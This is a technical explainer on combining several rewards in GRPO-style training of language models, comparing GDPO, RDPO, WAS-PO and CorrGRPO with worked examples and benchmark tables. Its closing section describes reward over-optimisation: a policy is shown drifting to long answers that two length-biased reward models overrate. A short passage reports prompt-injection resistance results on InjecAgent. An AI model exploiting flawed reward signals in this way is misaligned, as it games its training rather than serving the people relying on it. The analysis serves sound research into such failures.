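The GDPO paper's simplest example has two pass/fail rewards and two rollouts. The first rollout fails both tests. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1; if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in gap size. Before batch normalisation, GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, so a rollout that passes both tests gets twice the advantage of one that passes only one.

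That seems a real benefit, but their next example doesn't work as described. Two rollouts pass only the first test and a third passes only the second, so the first reward is (1, 1, 0) across the rollouts and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are zero too, although Liu and colleagues write that they would be non-zero. The first reward normalises to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every rollout.

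The same thing happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant total, because normalising them then produces opposite numbers. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would also break it under GRPO.

With three rewards, GDPO can separate rollouts that GRPO scores equally. Suppose that, of four rollouts, the first two pass only test 1, the third passes only test 2 and the fourth passes only test 3. The totals are equal again, but GDPO gives the first two rollouts −0.13 each and the last two +0.13 each. A test that only one rollout passed has a smaller standard deviation than a test that two passed, so passing it counts for slightly more. A designer may not want this, since a pass on each test was supposed to be worth the same.

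Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) extended the argument to continuous rewards in *BalCapRLa*, a paper on image captions. They proved that, if the other rollouts stay the same, GRPO's advantage depends only on the total of an answer's rewards. A caption that gains 0.2 in accuracy and loses 0.2 in fluency therefore gets the same advantage as before. GDPO also reduces several rewards to one number, so it must give some different combinations the same advantage too, but one reward makes up for another at a different rate than in GRPO.

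The number of distinct advantage values is a poor measure of a method's quality. Liu and colleagues count more of them under GDPO than under GRPO, and the gap widens with more rollouts or more rewards. But GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also gives slightly more distinct values than ordinary GRPO, and it did not improve the trained model in their tests. The difference in scale between rewards explains GDPO's results better than GRPO's loss of distinct values does.

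### Results on tool use and mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the right output format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was either 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs on a tool-calling benchmark.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
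|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training with either method, and the choice between them made a smaller difference. For the smaller model, GRPO added 12.3 points of accuracy, and using GDPO instead added another 2.6. For the larger model, the two methods differed by only 0.6 points on format.

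The version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation learned correctness about as well as GDPO during training but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of instability. The cause is probably a difference between groups, because correctness dominates within a group equally with or without the division. Each group had four rollouts. When they differ only in format, no reward lies more than 0.75 points from the group's mean, while differences in correctness can put a reward as much as 4.5 points away. Ordinary GRPO scales these deviations to the same size in both kinds of group. Without the division, groups that differ only in format produce much smaller updates than groups that differ in correctness.

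In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps. These are the results on AIME 2024, one of their five tests:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
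| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But every trained model in the table was less accurate than the model it started from. The paper's headline gain of up to 6.3 points on AIME is relative to GRPO, and a reader could easily take it for an improvement in mathematical ability. What the developers actually got was a much shorter response at some cost in accuracy, and GDPO reduced that cost. (A version that counted the length reward only for correct answers did better for the 7B model.)

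The loss of accuracy was smaller or absent on the other four tests. On the AMC competition problems, for example, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO. Across all three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen, so the evidence for better length control is stronger than the evidence for better reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 2.3 points is less than one problem, although averaging 16 attempts at each problem makes the figures steadier.

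GDPO controls length better than GRPO because it penalises rare length violations much more heavily, even when the answer is correct. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one answer, a correct one, is too long. Under GRPO, the long answer gets the same total reward as a wrong answer of acceptable length, and its advantage is −0.85. GDPO normalises the two rewards separately. The length reward has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in this group, so the long answer's normalised length score is −3.75. Its normalised correctness score is +0.97. The sum is −2.78, or about −2 after a batch normalisation that divides by 1.4.

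Liu and colleagues also tried three rewards on programming problems, adding one for code that runs without errors. The share of tests passed differed between the two methods by at most 0.7 points on four benchmarks. GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four.

### Evidence from other teams

Two other teams have tested the order of the steps. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without using the correct answers. One reward was the share of rollouts that reached the same final answer. The other, self-certainty, measured how confident the model was in the tokens it wrote.

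One experiment compared normalising each reward before adding them with adding the rewards first and normalising the total, and kept everything else the same. With separate normalisation, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, peaked at 73.0% and was 67.2% at step 280. When the total was normalised instead, accuracy peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. The advantages had the same overall size in both versions, so larger updates can't explain the difference.

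The team also measured how much each reward contributed to the gradient with respect to the token log-probabilities. When they added the rewards before normalising, self-certainty contributed 10 to 20 times as much as the agreement reward. With separate normalisation, the two contributions were similar in size. This is the most direct evidence that variance dominance occurs in language-model training, and it matches the theorem's prediction.

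The harm depends on which reward dominates. In the same project, training on self-certainty alone reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero because the model learned to repeat a confident but empty template, so giving that reward most of the influence was bound to go badly. If the more reliable reward had had the larger spread, adding the rewards first might have done little harm. Joarder and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

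Ye and colleagues also found a large difference between normalising rewards separately and adding them before normalising. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images, using three equally weighted rewards from 0 to 1 for accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and quality of language. On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with separate normalisation and 38.0 after training with the rewards added first. The model trained with the rewards added first also did worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks, and its captions became shorter.

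Rewards with the same range can still need separate normalisation, because their scores may vary by different amounts. But captioning results in this project were also sensitive to other settings. Raising the maximum caption length from five to six times the reference length moved the score on one benchmark from −72.0 to −36.7. An isolated comparison in such a setting is therefore good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

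### What per-reward normalisation costs

Dividing each reward by its own spread changes what the policy is training for. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, showed that, if the means and standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\right]$$

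where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ among the answers to prompt $x$. The weight of each reward is therefore different for every prompt. GRPO rescales prompts as well, but it uses one divisor for all the rewards on a prompt, so their weights relative to each other stay the same.

Suppose correctness, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5 on two prompts, while a preference score has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. If each reward is divided by its standard deviation on each prompt and the two are weighted equally, a correct answer counts the same as 0.4 points of preference on the first prompt and 0.02 points on the second. The designer probably didn't intend the trade-off to vary this way between prompts.

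The effect is small for pass/fail rewards. Olaleye and colleagues point out that with four rollouts, a pass/fail reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58. With 16 rollouts, the standard deviation ranges from 0.25 to 0.52, and for continuous rewards it can be close to zero.

Normalising each reward separately makes noise a bigger problem. If all the answers to the second prompt are equally good and the reward model's scores differ by chance, the noise has little effect on GRPO with the summed reward, because differences of 0.01 are tiny next to those in correctness. GDPO enlarges them until they have as much influence as correctness.

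Normalisation also erases differences in scale that a designer intended. Suppose one answer out of 16 is dangerous and a safety reward gives it −10, while every other answer gets 0. The dangerous answer's normalised score is −3.75, and it would be the same if the penalty were −1 or −0.1. Ichihara and colleagues proved that multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the advantage. This is convenient when a reward model's scale is arbitrary, but it is a drawback when the designer chose the scale to reflect how bad a failure is, because they then have to use the reward's weight to do that.

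Olaleye and colleagues point out that the right method depends on what the reward weights represent. If each weight is the value of one point of the raw reward, adding the rewards before normalising is correct, and a reward with a larger spread should have more influence. Normalising each reward separately is appropriate when the units are arbitrary, as they usually are for a reward model.

One compromise is to scale each reward by its standard deviation over the whole batch. This corrects for arbitrary units but keeps small differences on a single prompt small. Olaleye and colleagues combined batch-level normalisation with whitening, and with two rewards their method reached a lower training reward than GDPO. A control with three runs suggested that the normalisation caused the shortfall, but they call this evidence weak.

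### Ties, outliers and Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalisation

Bai and colleagues were concerned about how GDPO treats groups with ties or extreme scores. If one answer scores far above the rest, it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The other answers then get nearly identical normalized scores, mostly below average, and the high-scoring answer drives much of the update.

Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalisation, which they used for LongCat-Flash, replaces the first step of GDPO. For each reward, it sorts the scores in a group from lowest to highest, $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_G$, and measures the gap between each pair of neighbours on a logarithmic scale:

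$$\text{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1} - r_j}{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is the interquartile range of that reward over the whole batch (the width of the middle half of its scores), and $\beta$ controls the strength of the compression. The logarithm keeps small gaps almost in proportion and shrinks large ones. The method then divides each gap by their total and uses the results to space the answers between the bottom and top of a probability scale. Finally, it converts each position into the standard normal quantile at that probability.

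For example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and five answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, with an interquartile range of 2. Each gap of 1 becomes 0.41 and the gap of 16 becomes 2.20, so the largest gap is about 5 times the others instead of 16 times. If the lowest answer has a probability of 0.1 and the highest 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Raw score | GDPO's normalised score | Magnitude-Aware Quantile score |
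|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | −1.28 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| 3 | −0.38 | −0.55 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| 20 | +1.77 | +1.28 |

Under GDPO, the best answer accounts for half of the group's total absolute advantage. With the new method, its share is 30%, and the differences among the other four answers are much clearer. A method based only on rank would space all five answers evenly, losing the information that the best one scored far higher than the rest.

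In the LongCat-Flash run, Bai and colleagues found that this normalisation reduced the largest rollout's share of the advantage on all four kinds of prompt and spread the update over more of the group. These measurements describe the training signal. A more even signal is better only if the extreme scores were misleading, because compressing the score of an answer that really is far better than the rest discards useful information.

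The method also doesn't solve the problem of noise. Because it divides the gaps between scores by their total, scores of 0.800, 0.801 and 0.802 end up as far apart as scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model's random differences between equally good answers would still be stretched to the full range and count as much as correctness.

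## What correlation between rewards does to their weights

Normalising each reward separately gives all of them the same spread, but the correlations between them remain. For example, programs that pass their tests also run without errors, and thorough answers tend to be long. Positive or negative correlations can make the weighted sum follow a reward much more closely than its weight suggests, or even tend to fall as that reward rises.

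### Double counting

Suppose a designer normalises two rewards and gives accuracy a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3. The covariance of each reward with the total is a rough guide to how strongly training on the total favours answers that do well on that reward. For weights $w_k$ and correlations $\rho_{jk}$, Olaleye and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Cov}(\text{total}, A_k) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

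If accuracy and format are uncorrelated, the covariances equal the weights, 1 and 0.3. If their correlation is 0.8, accuracy has a covariance of 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24 and format has one of 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.10. The total then correlates almost as strongly with format as with accuracy, although format has less than a third of the weight.

Most of format's covariance of 1.10 comes from its correlation with accuracy rather than from its own weight. Even with a weight of zero, format would have a covariance of 0.8, because well-formatted answers are usually accurate and training favours accurate answers. A high covariance is therefore not a fault in itself, and it does no harm if the designer wants both accuracy and good formatting.

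The harm is clearer when the overlapping rewards are combined with a different one. Suppose two graders always give the same score for quality, an unrelated reward measures brevity, and all three have a weight of 1. The total is then twice the quality score plus the brevity score. Its correlation is 0.89 with quality and 0.45 with brevity. With only one quality grader, both correlations would be 0.71.

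Olaleye and colleagues measured the correlations between rewards while training a small model to use software tools. The average correlation was about 0.65 between accuracy and format, and 0.80 between format and length. At those correlations, the covariance terms make up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. But much of the correlation came from the reward design, which gave no credit for format or length unless the answer earned some for accuracy. The measurements also pool answers to different prompts, while GDPO compares answers to the same prompt, where the correlations may be quite different.

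### Cancellation

If accuracy and format have a correlation of −0.8, the same formula gives accuracy a covariance of 0.76 and format one of −0.50. Training then tends to lower format despite its positive weight, because better-formatted answers are mostly less accurate and accuracy has the larger weight. With these weights, this happens whenever the correlation is below −0.3.

It also happened in the example of four invented answers. After per-reward normalisation, preference had the same weight as correctness and length. But its correlation was −0.95 with length and −0.32 with correctness, so its covariance with the total was 1 − 0.95 − 0.32 = −0.27. Normalisation stopped preference from dominating, but in this group it overcorrected, so answers with higher preference rewards tended to get lower totals.

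Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, measure how much of the signal survives this cancellation. For answer $n$, with normalised rewards $A_n^i$, they compute

$$\text{SNR}_n = \frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_n^i\right|}{\sum_i \left|w_i A_n^i\right|}$$

The ratio is 1 when all the normalised scores for an answer have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Invented answer A had scores of +0.87, −1.10 and +0.87, which add up to 0.64 out of a possible 2.83, so its ratio is 0.23.

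GD²PO drops an answer from the update if the answer's ratio is below a threshold. A stricter version drops every answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. Both versions also shrink the update for prompts that lose many answers this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO and GDPO on tool use and on balancing helpfulness with safety.

Filtering has drawbacks, though. The strict version would drop all four invented answers, leaving no training signal from that prompt. An answer that gains on one reward and loses as much on another may be average overall, in which case an advantage near zero is correct. Such answers also show how the rewards trade off, which the weights were supposed to settle.

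Another response is to change the weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) introduces COVER, which tracks the covariance between each reward and the advantage, with the advantage adjusted for clipping. When a reward's covariance falls below a target, COVER raises that reward's weight for the next update. The target is above zero because a small positive covariance means slow improvement, which noise can easily reverse. In the example with a correlation of −0.8, format's covariance is positive only when its weight is above 0.8, and accuracy's covariance becomes negative when format's weight is above 1.25.

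*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that adding normalised advantages still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting preferences will interfere in the gradient however carefully a designer scales them.

### What a weight could mean

Whether a designer should correct for correlation depends on what the weights are for. Olaleye and colleagues describe three possible readings.

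A weight can be read as the value of one point of the raw reward. If a correct answer is worth 1 and good formatting is worth 0.3, an answer with both is worth 1.3, whether or not the two usually occur together. On this reading, correlation needs no correction, which favours adding the raw rewards as GRPO does.

A weight can instead apply to a decorrelated component. These components are calculated from the rewards so that they are uncorrelated with each other and each is as close as possible to one of the original rewards. Olaleye and colleagues interpret weights this way because they think a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length is correlated with accuracy.

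The remaining option is to treat each reward's weight as its intended covariance with the total, which would make the covariances in the example exactly 1 and 0.3. Olaleye and colleagues mention this option but don't develop it.

The table applies the readings to the example with a correlation of 0.8, assuming both raw rewards already have a standard deviation of 1. Each cell gives accuracy first and format second.

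| What the weights 1 and 0.3 apply to | Multipliers on the rewards | Covariances with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.24 and 1.10 |
| Decorrelated components | 1.27 and −0.30 | 1.03 and 0.72 |
| Covariance with the total | 2.11 and −1.39 | 1.00 and 0.30 |

Both corrections subtract the format reward at this correlation, but a designer who gave formatting a weight of 0.3 probably didn't mean to penalise it. The raw-reward reading never subtracts a reward whose weight is positive, so it seems the safest default. If two rewards measure the same thing, the designer can merge them or lower their weights, which is simpler than either correction.

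### How whitening works

Whitening puts the decorrelated reading into practice. Bai and colleagues used it in Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO), the method behind the LongCat-Flash run, and Olaleye and colleagues used it in Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO). RDPO comes from a company technical report and WAS-PO from a preprint, and neither paper records any peer review. The procedure is much the same in both:

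1. Normalise each reward. RDPO applies Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalisation within each prompt's group, while WAS-PO uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch.
2. Estimate the matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the rewards vary together. A single batch gives a noisy estimate, so both methods keep a running average. WAS-PO gives the newest batch a weight of 1%. RDPO waits five training steps before it starts whitening.
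3. Calculate the inverse square root of the matrix, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$.
4. Multiply each answer's list of normalised rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$.
5. Add up the results, with equal weights in RDPO and the designer's weights in WAS-PO, and normalise the totals across the batch.

Because LongCat-Flash's rewards differ between kinds of prompt, RDPO takes only the part of the matrix that covers the rewards in use.

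With two rewards, any pair of scores splits into a shared part, their average, and a difference part, half the gap between them. Whitening with the inverse square root divides the shared part by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and the difference part by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, it divides the shared part by 1.34 and multiplies the difference part by 2.24. Rare disagreements between the rewards then count as much as their frequent agreement.

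There are infinitely many ways to whiten a set of signals, because rotating signals that are already white leaves them white. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five common ones and recommends ZCA-cor whitening when the new signals should resemble the originals as closely as possible. WAS-PO uses ZCA-cor. The resemblance matters because a weight on "format" means little if it applies to a component that no longer resembles the format reward.

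Whitening may do less in RDPO than its description suggests. If two rewards have the same variance and the same weight, whitening multiplies their total by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which leaves their balance and the ranking of the answers unchanged. Three of LongCat-Flash's four kinds of prompt (mathematics, code and instruction following) use two equally weighted rewards. On those prompts, whitening mostly changes how much one kind of prompt counts relative to another. Before the batch normalisation, a correlation of 0.5 shrinks the advantages by 18% and a correlation of −0.5 enlarges them by 41%. The balance between rewards could still shift a little if the normalised scores have unequal variances, and it could shift more on writing prompts, which have three rewards.

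### RDPO's efficiency measure

Bai and colleagues evaluate the combined signal with a measure they call Effective Information Efficiency. It is the product of two numbers:

$$\eta_{\text{proj}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{n\sum_k w_k^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{corr}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{j,k} |\rho_{jk}|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rewards and $w_k$ is the multiplier on reward $k$ after standardising that reward. The number $\eta_{\text{proj}}$ is 1 when all the multipliers are equal, as they are in GDPO. GRPO's multipliers are the rewards' standard deviations, so for two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, $\eta_{\text{proj}}$ is 36/52, or 0.69. The number $\eta_{\text{corr}}$ falls as correlations get stronger. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, it is $1/(1+|\rho|)$, which is 0.56 when $\rho$ is 0.8.

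RDPO had higher efficiency ($\eta_{\text{corr}}$) than GDPO throughout training. This is weak evidence for the method, because its whitening step is designed to remove the correlations that lower efficiency. With two equally weighted rewards of equal variance, whitening raises $\eta_{\text{corr}}$ from 0.56 to 1 without changing any answer's share of the advantage within its group.

The measure also gives correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 the same penalty, although the rewards overlap in the first case and cancel in the second. It also penalizes deliberate weighting, so weights of 1 and 0.3 on uncorrelated rewards score only 0.78, even if the designer wants those weights.

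### When whitening reverses a reward

Whitening can turn a positive weight into a negative multiplier, as it did for the format reward in the table of readings. For two rewards, Olaleye and colleagues proved exactly when this happens.

Let the weights be $a$ and $b$, with $a > b > 0$. Like the scores, the weights have a shared part, $(a+b)/2$, and a difference part, $(a-b)/2$. Whitening divides them by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so the multiplier on the lighter reward becomes

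$$v_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

This is negative when the second term is larger than the first. Squaring both terms and clearing the fractions gives $(a-b)^2(1+\rho) > (a+b)^2(1-\rho)$, which simplifies to

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The threshold is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55, for weights of 1 and 0.3, and 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5. A reversal never occurs when the weights are equal or the correlation is negative.

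| Correlation | Multiplier on accuracy | Multiplier on format | Inversion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 | 0.69 |

As the correlation between the accuracy and format rewards approaches 1, whitening makes the total proportional to accuracy minus format. With more than two rewards, whitening similarly reverses the sign of the one with the smaller weight in any nearly identical pair. Olaleye and colleagues use the inversion index as a warning sign for any number of rewards. The index is the size of the most negative multiplier divided by the largest positive one, or zero if no multiplier is negative.

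With a negative multiplier on format, training favors the worse-formatted of two equally accurate answers. Whether the format score falls depends on how easily the policy can drop the formatting without losing accuracy.

### The format reward that fell from 0.67 to 0.13

Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1. The format reward had a weight of 0.3 and was given only to correct answers that ended with a set phrase or a boxed result. Nearly every correct answer had the right format at first, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. The figures are average rewards over three runs.

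| Method and reward | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAS-PO, accuracy | 0.675 | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| WAS-PO, format | 0.666 | 0.277 | 0.132 |
| GDPO, accuracy | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| GDPO, format | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.863 |

The figures at step 10 imply that WAS-PO placed a correct, unformatted answer about three times as far above a wrong answer as it placed a correct, formatted one. Leaving out the formatting did not lower accuracy, because the checker accepted the last number in the response if it found no box. The policy learned to leave out the formatting, and it also ended up less accurate than the policy trained with GDPO.

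The slow running average prolonged the problem. By step 50, the actual correlation had fallen to about 0.41, below the threshold of 0.55. But the estimate started near 0.98 and could hardly have dropped below the threshold before step 58, so whitening kept penalising the format reward even though it no longer overlapped much with accuracy. If the actual correlation stayed at or below 0.41, the format reward's multiplier should have been positive again by about step 190. The published figures cover only steps 10, 50 and 500, so they don't show whether format had started to recover.

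A developer would have had to look at the multipliers to catch this early, because format's covariance with the whitened total would not have revealed it. At a correlation of 0.98, that covariance is still positive, at 0.87, because the formatted answers include nearly all the correct ones.

### Higher training reward, no better on new prompts

WAS-PO did better by its own training measure when Olaleye and colleagues trained the same model to call tools. They added rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure in that order, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training reward is the weighted total averaged over 500 steps, and its maximum depends on the number of rewards. The held-out score is the average accuracy reward on 500 new prompts.

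| Rewards | Runs | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | 7 | Held-out score | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 7 | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| | 7 | Held-out score | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 3 | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| | 2 | Held-out score | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, and it was higher in all ten pairs of runs. But its held-out score was lower in every setting. The difference was too small to be significant with three rewards, and with four it was 0.03 in only two runs. Plain GRPO did as well as GDPO or better on held-out prompts with two and four rewards, so neither form of normalisation clearly helped there.

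The comparison also can't isolate the effect of whitening, because WAS-PO changes the normalisation too, and the team controlled for that only with two rewards. They acknowledge that the gains with three and four rewards are attributable to the method as a whole.

WAS-PO can't have gained by applying the intended weights more faithfully, because at the average correlations it gave length a negative multiplier with three rewards, and both length and structure negative multipliers with four. One possible explanation for its gains is that GDPO tends to enlarge noise. Among answers that earned any credit for accuracy, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and 0.76, so GDPO may have amplified differences that hardly mattered.

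The inversion index didn't predict which runs would fail. None of the tool-calling runs collapsed, although the index could have reached 1.01 with three rewards and 0.82 with four if all the correlations had peaked at the same time. In the mathematics run that did collapse, it was 0.69. The length reward could change so little that reversing it did little damage, whereas the policy could lose the format reward entirely. Olaleye and colleagues therefore suggest that developers watch the multipliers and either set negative ones to zero or switch whitening off when a reversed reward keeps falling. They haven't tested either safeguard.

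They also advise whitening a safety reward only if its multiplier can't go negative. None of their experiments used a safety reward or a learned reward model, but the condition for reversal applies to any two rewards. A safety score with a small weight and a strong positive correlation with a helpfulness score would meet it.

### CorrGRPO changes only the size of the update

Hu and colleagues take correlation into account without whitening. CorrGRPO (Correlation-Normalized GRPO) adds up the weighted rewards and subtracts the group's mean, just as GRPO does. It then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, instead of the standard deviation of the total:

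$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \left(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k} \rho_{jk}}}$$

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. Two uncorrelated rewards therefore give a divisor of $\sqrt{2}$, and two identical ones give a divisor of 2. Hu and colleagues aim to let every reward affect the divisor equally. In their example with three rewards, the reward with the largest spread accounts for 91% of the variance that GRPO's divisor is based on, although it is almost uncorrelated with the other two.

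But the numerator is the same as GRPO's, so CorrGRPO only multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number. Hu and colleagues prove that this preserves the direction of the group's reward gradient. The four invented answers have advantages of plus or minus 0.87 under GRPO and plus or minus 1.46 under CorrGRPO, with the same signs. Answer A, which is correct and short, still becomes less likely, and the effect is stronger than under GRPO because conflicting rewards make the divisor smaller.

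CorrGRPO therefore changes how much each prompt contributes to the update, but it doesn't correct double counting or stop a reward with a large spread from dominating. If two identical graders score quality and a third reward scores brevity, quality still counts twice. With a single reward, the divisor is 1, so CorrGRPO becomes GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Some of its benefit may come from removing that division, but Hu and colleagues mainly compare it with ordinary GRPO and, on coding, GDPO.

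For coding, they combined seven rewards. The largest weights were 0.60 for passing all the tests, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference program and 0.25 for running without errors. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
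| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO has the best average at every size, but some individual measures fell. With the 7B model, 80.7% of programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% under GRPO. The 3B model also lost two points on that measure. The 1.5B model solved 10.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, fewer than with GRPO (13.1%) or before training (10.9%). Its correct programs were faster than the reference solution 46.7% of the time, more often than with GRPO (40.0%) but much less often than before training (58.9%).

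The result also looks less impressive in tests with other training methods. DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO that change how clipping works, and DAPO also discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. They achieved most of CorrGRPO's gain over GRPO without correcting for correlation, averaging 50.7% and 50.3% on the 7B model. Adding CorrGRPO's divisor raised those averages to 50.9% and 51.6%, but adding it to GDPO lowered the average from 48.9% to 48.2%. With GDPO, the divisor scales the whole batch by one number, much like a change in the learning rate.

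In tool calling, CorrGRPO produced more completely correct calls than GRPO with all three models, but the test on the training dataset had only 71 calls. CorrGRPO got three more calls right there with one model and one more with each of the other two. On API-Bank, a separate benchmark, the gains were between 1.1 and 3.9 points.

The strongest results are for the agents that Hu and colleagues trained to resist malicious instructions. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, 5.5% to 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.8% to 13.9% under GRPO. On another unseen benchmark, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B. On the benchmark used for training, Qwen3-8B's combined score fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%. This paper is also a preprint with no record of peer review. Its models have at most 8 billion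 parameters, and its main tables don't show variation between training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

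## Why several reward models can be over-optimised together

Developers can measure the correlation between rewards only on answers they already have. Training then moves the policy towards answers with unusually high scores, which may be quite different from the earlier ones. Two reward models that were accurate on the old answers can both be inaccurate on the new ones. If their errors are in the same direction, the second model gives little protection against the first one's errors.

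### Two scores that share a preference for length

In this example with invented numbers, two reward models score six answers to the same question. Each has learned to score longer answers higher, and each also makes small errors of its own. The policy produces the four shorter answers before training and the two longest only later.

| Length in words | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average score |
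|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 200 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 300 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 400 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 800 | 3 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 13 |

On the first four answers, the models' scores correlate at 0.89 and 0.95 with true quality and at 0.71 with each other. Their errors cancel, so the average score equals the true quality of each answer. A developer who checked only these answers would have good reason to trust the average.

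Both models give their highest score to the 1,200-word answer, which is the worst of the six. Across all six answers, the average of their scores has a correlation of −0.47 with quality. The correlation between the two models' scores has risen to 0.97 because the error they share is now larger than their separate errors.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't help here, because it preserves each model's ranking of the answers. Whitening two equally weighted rewards doesn't change the ranking by their total either.

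### Over-optimisation curves

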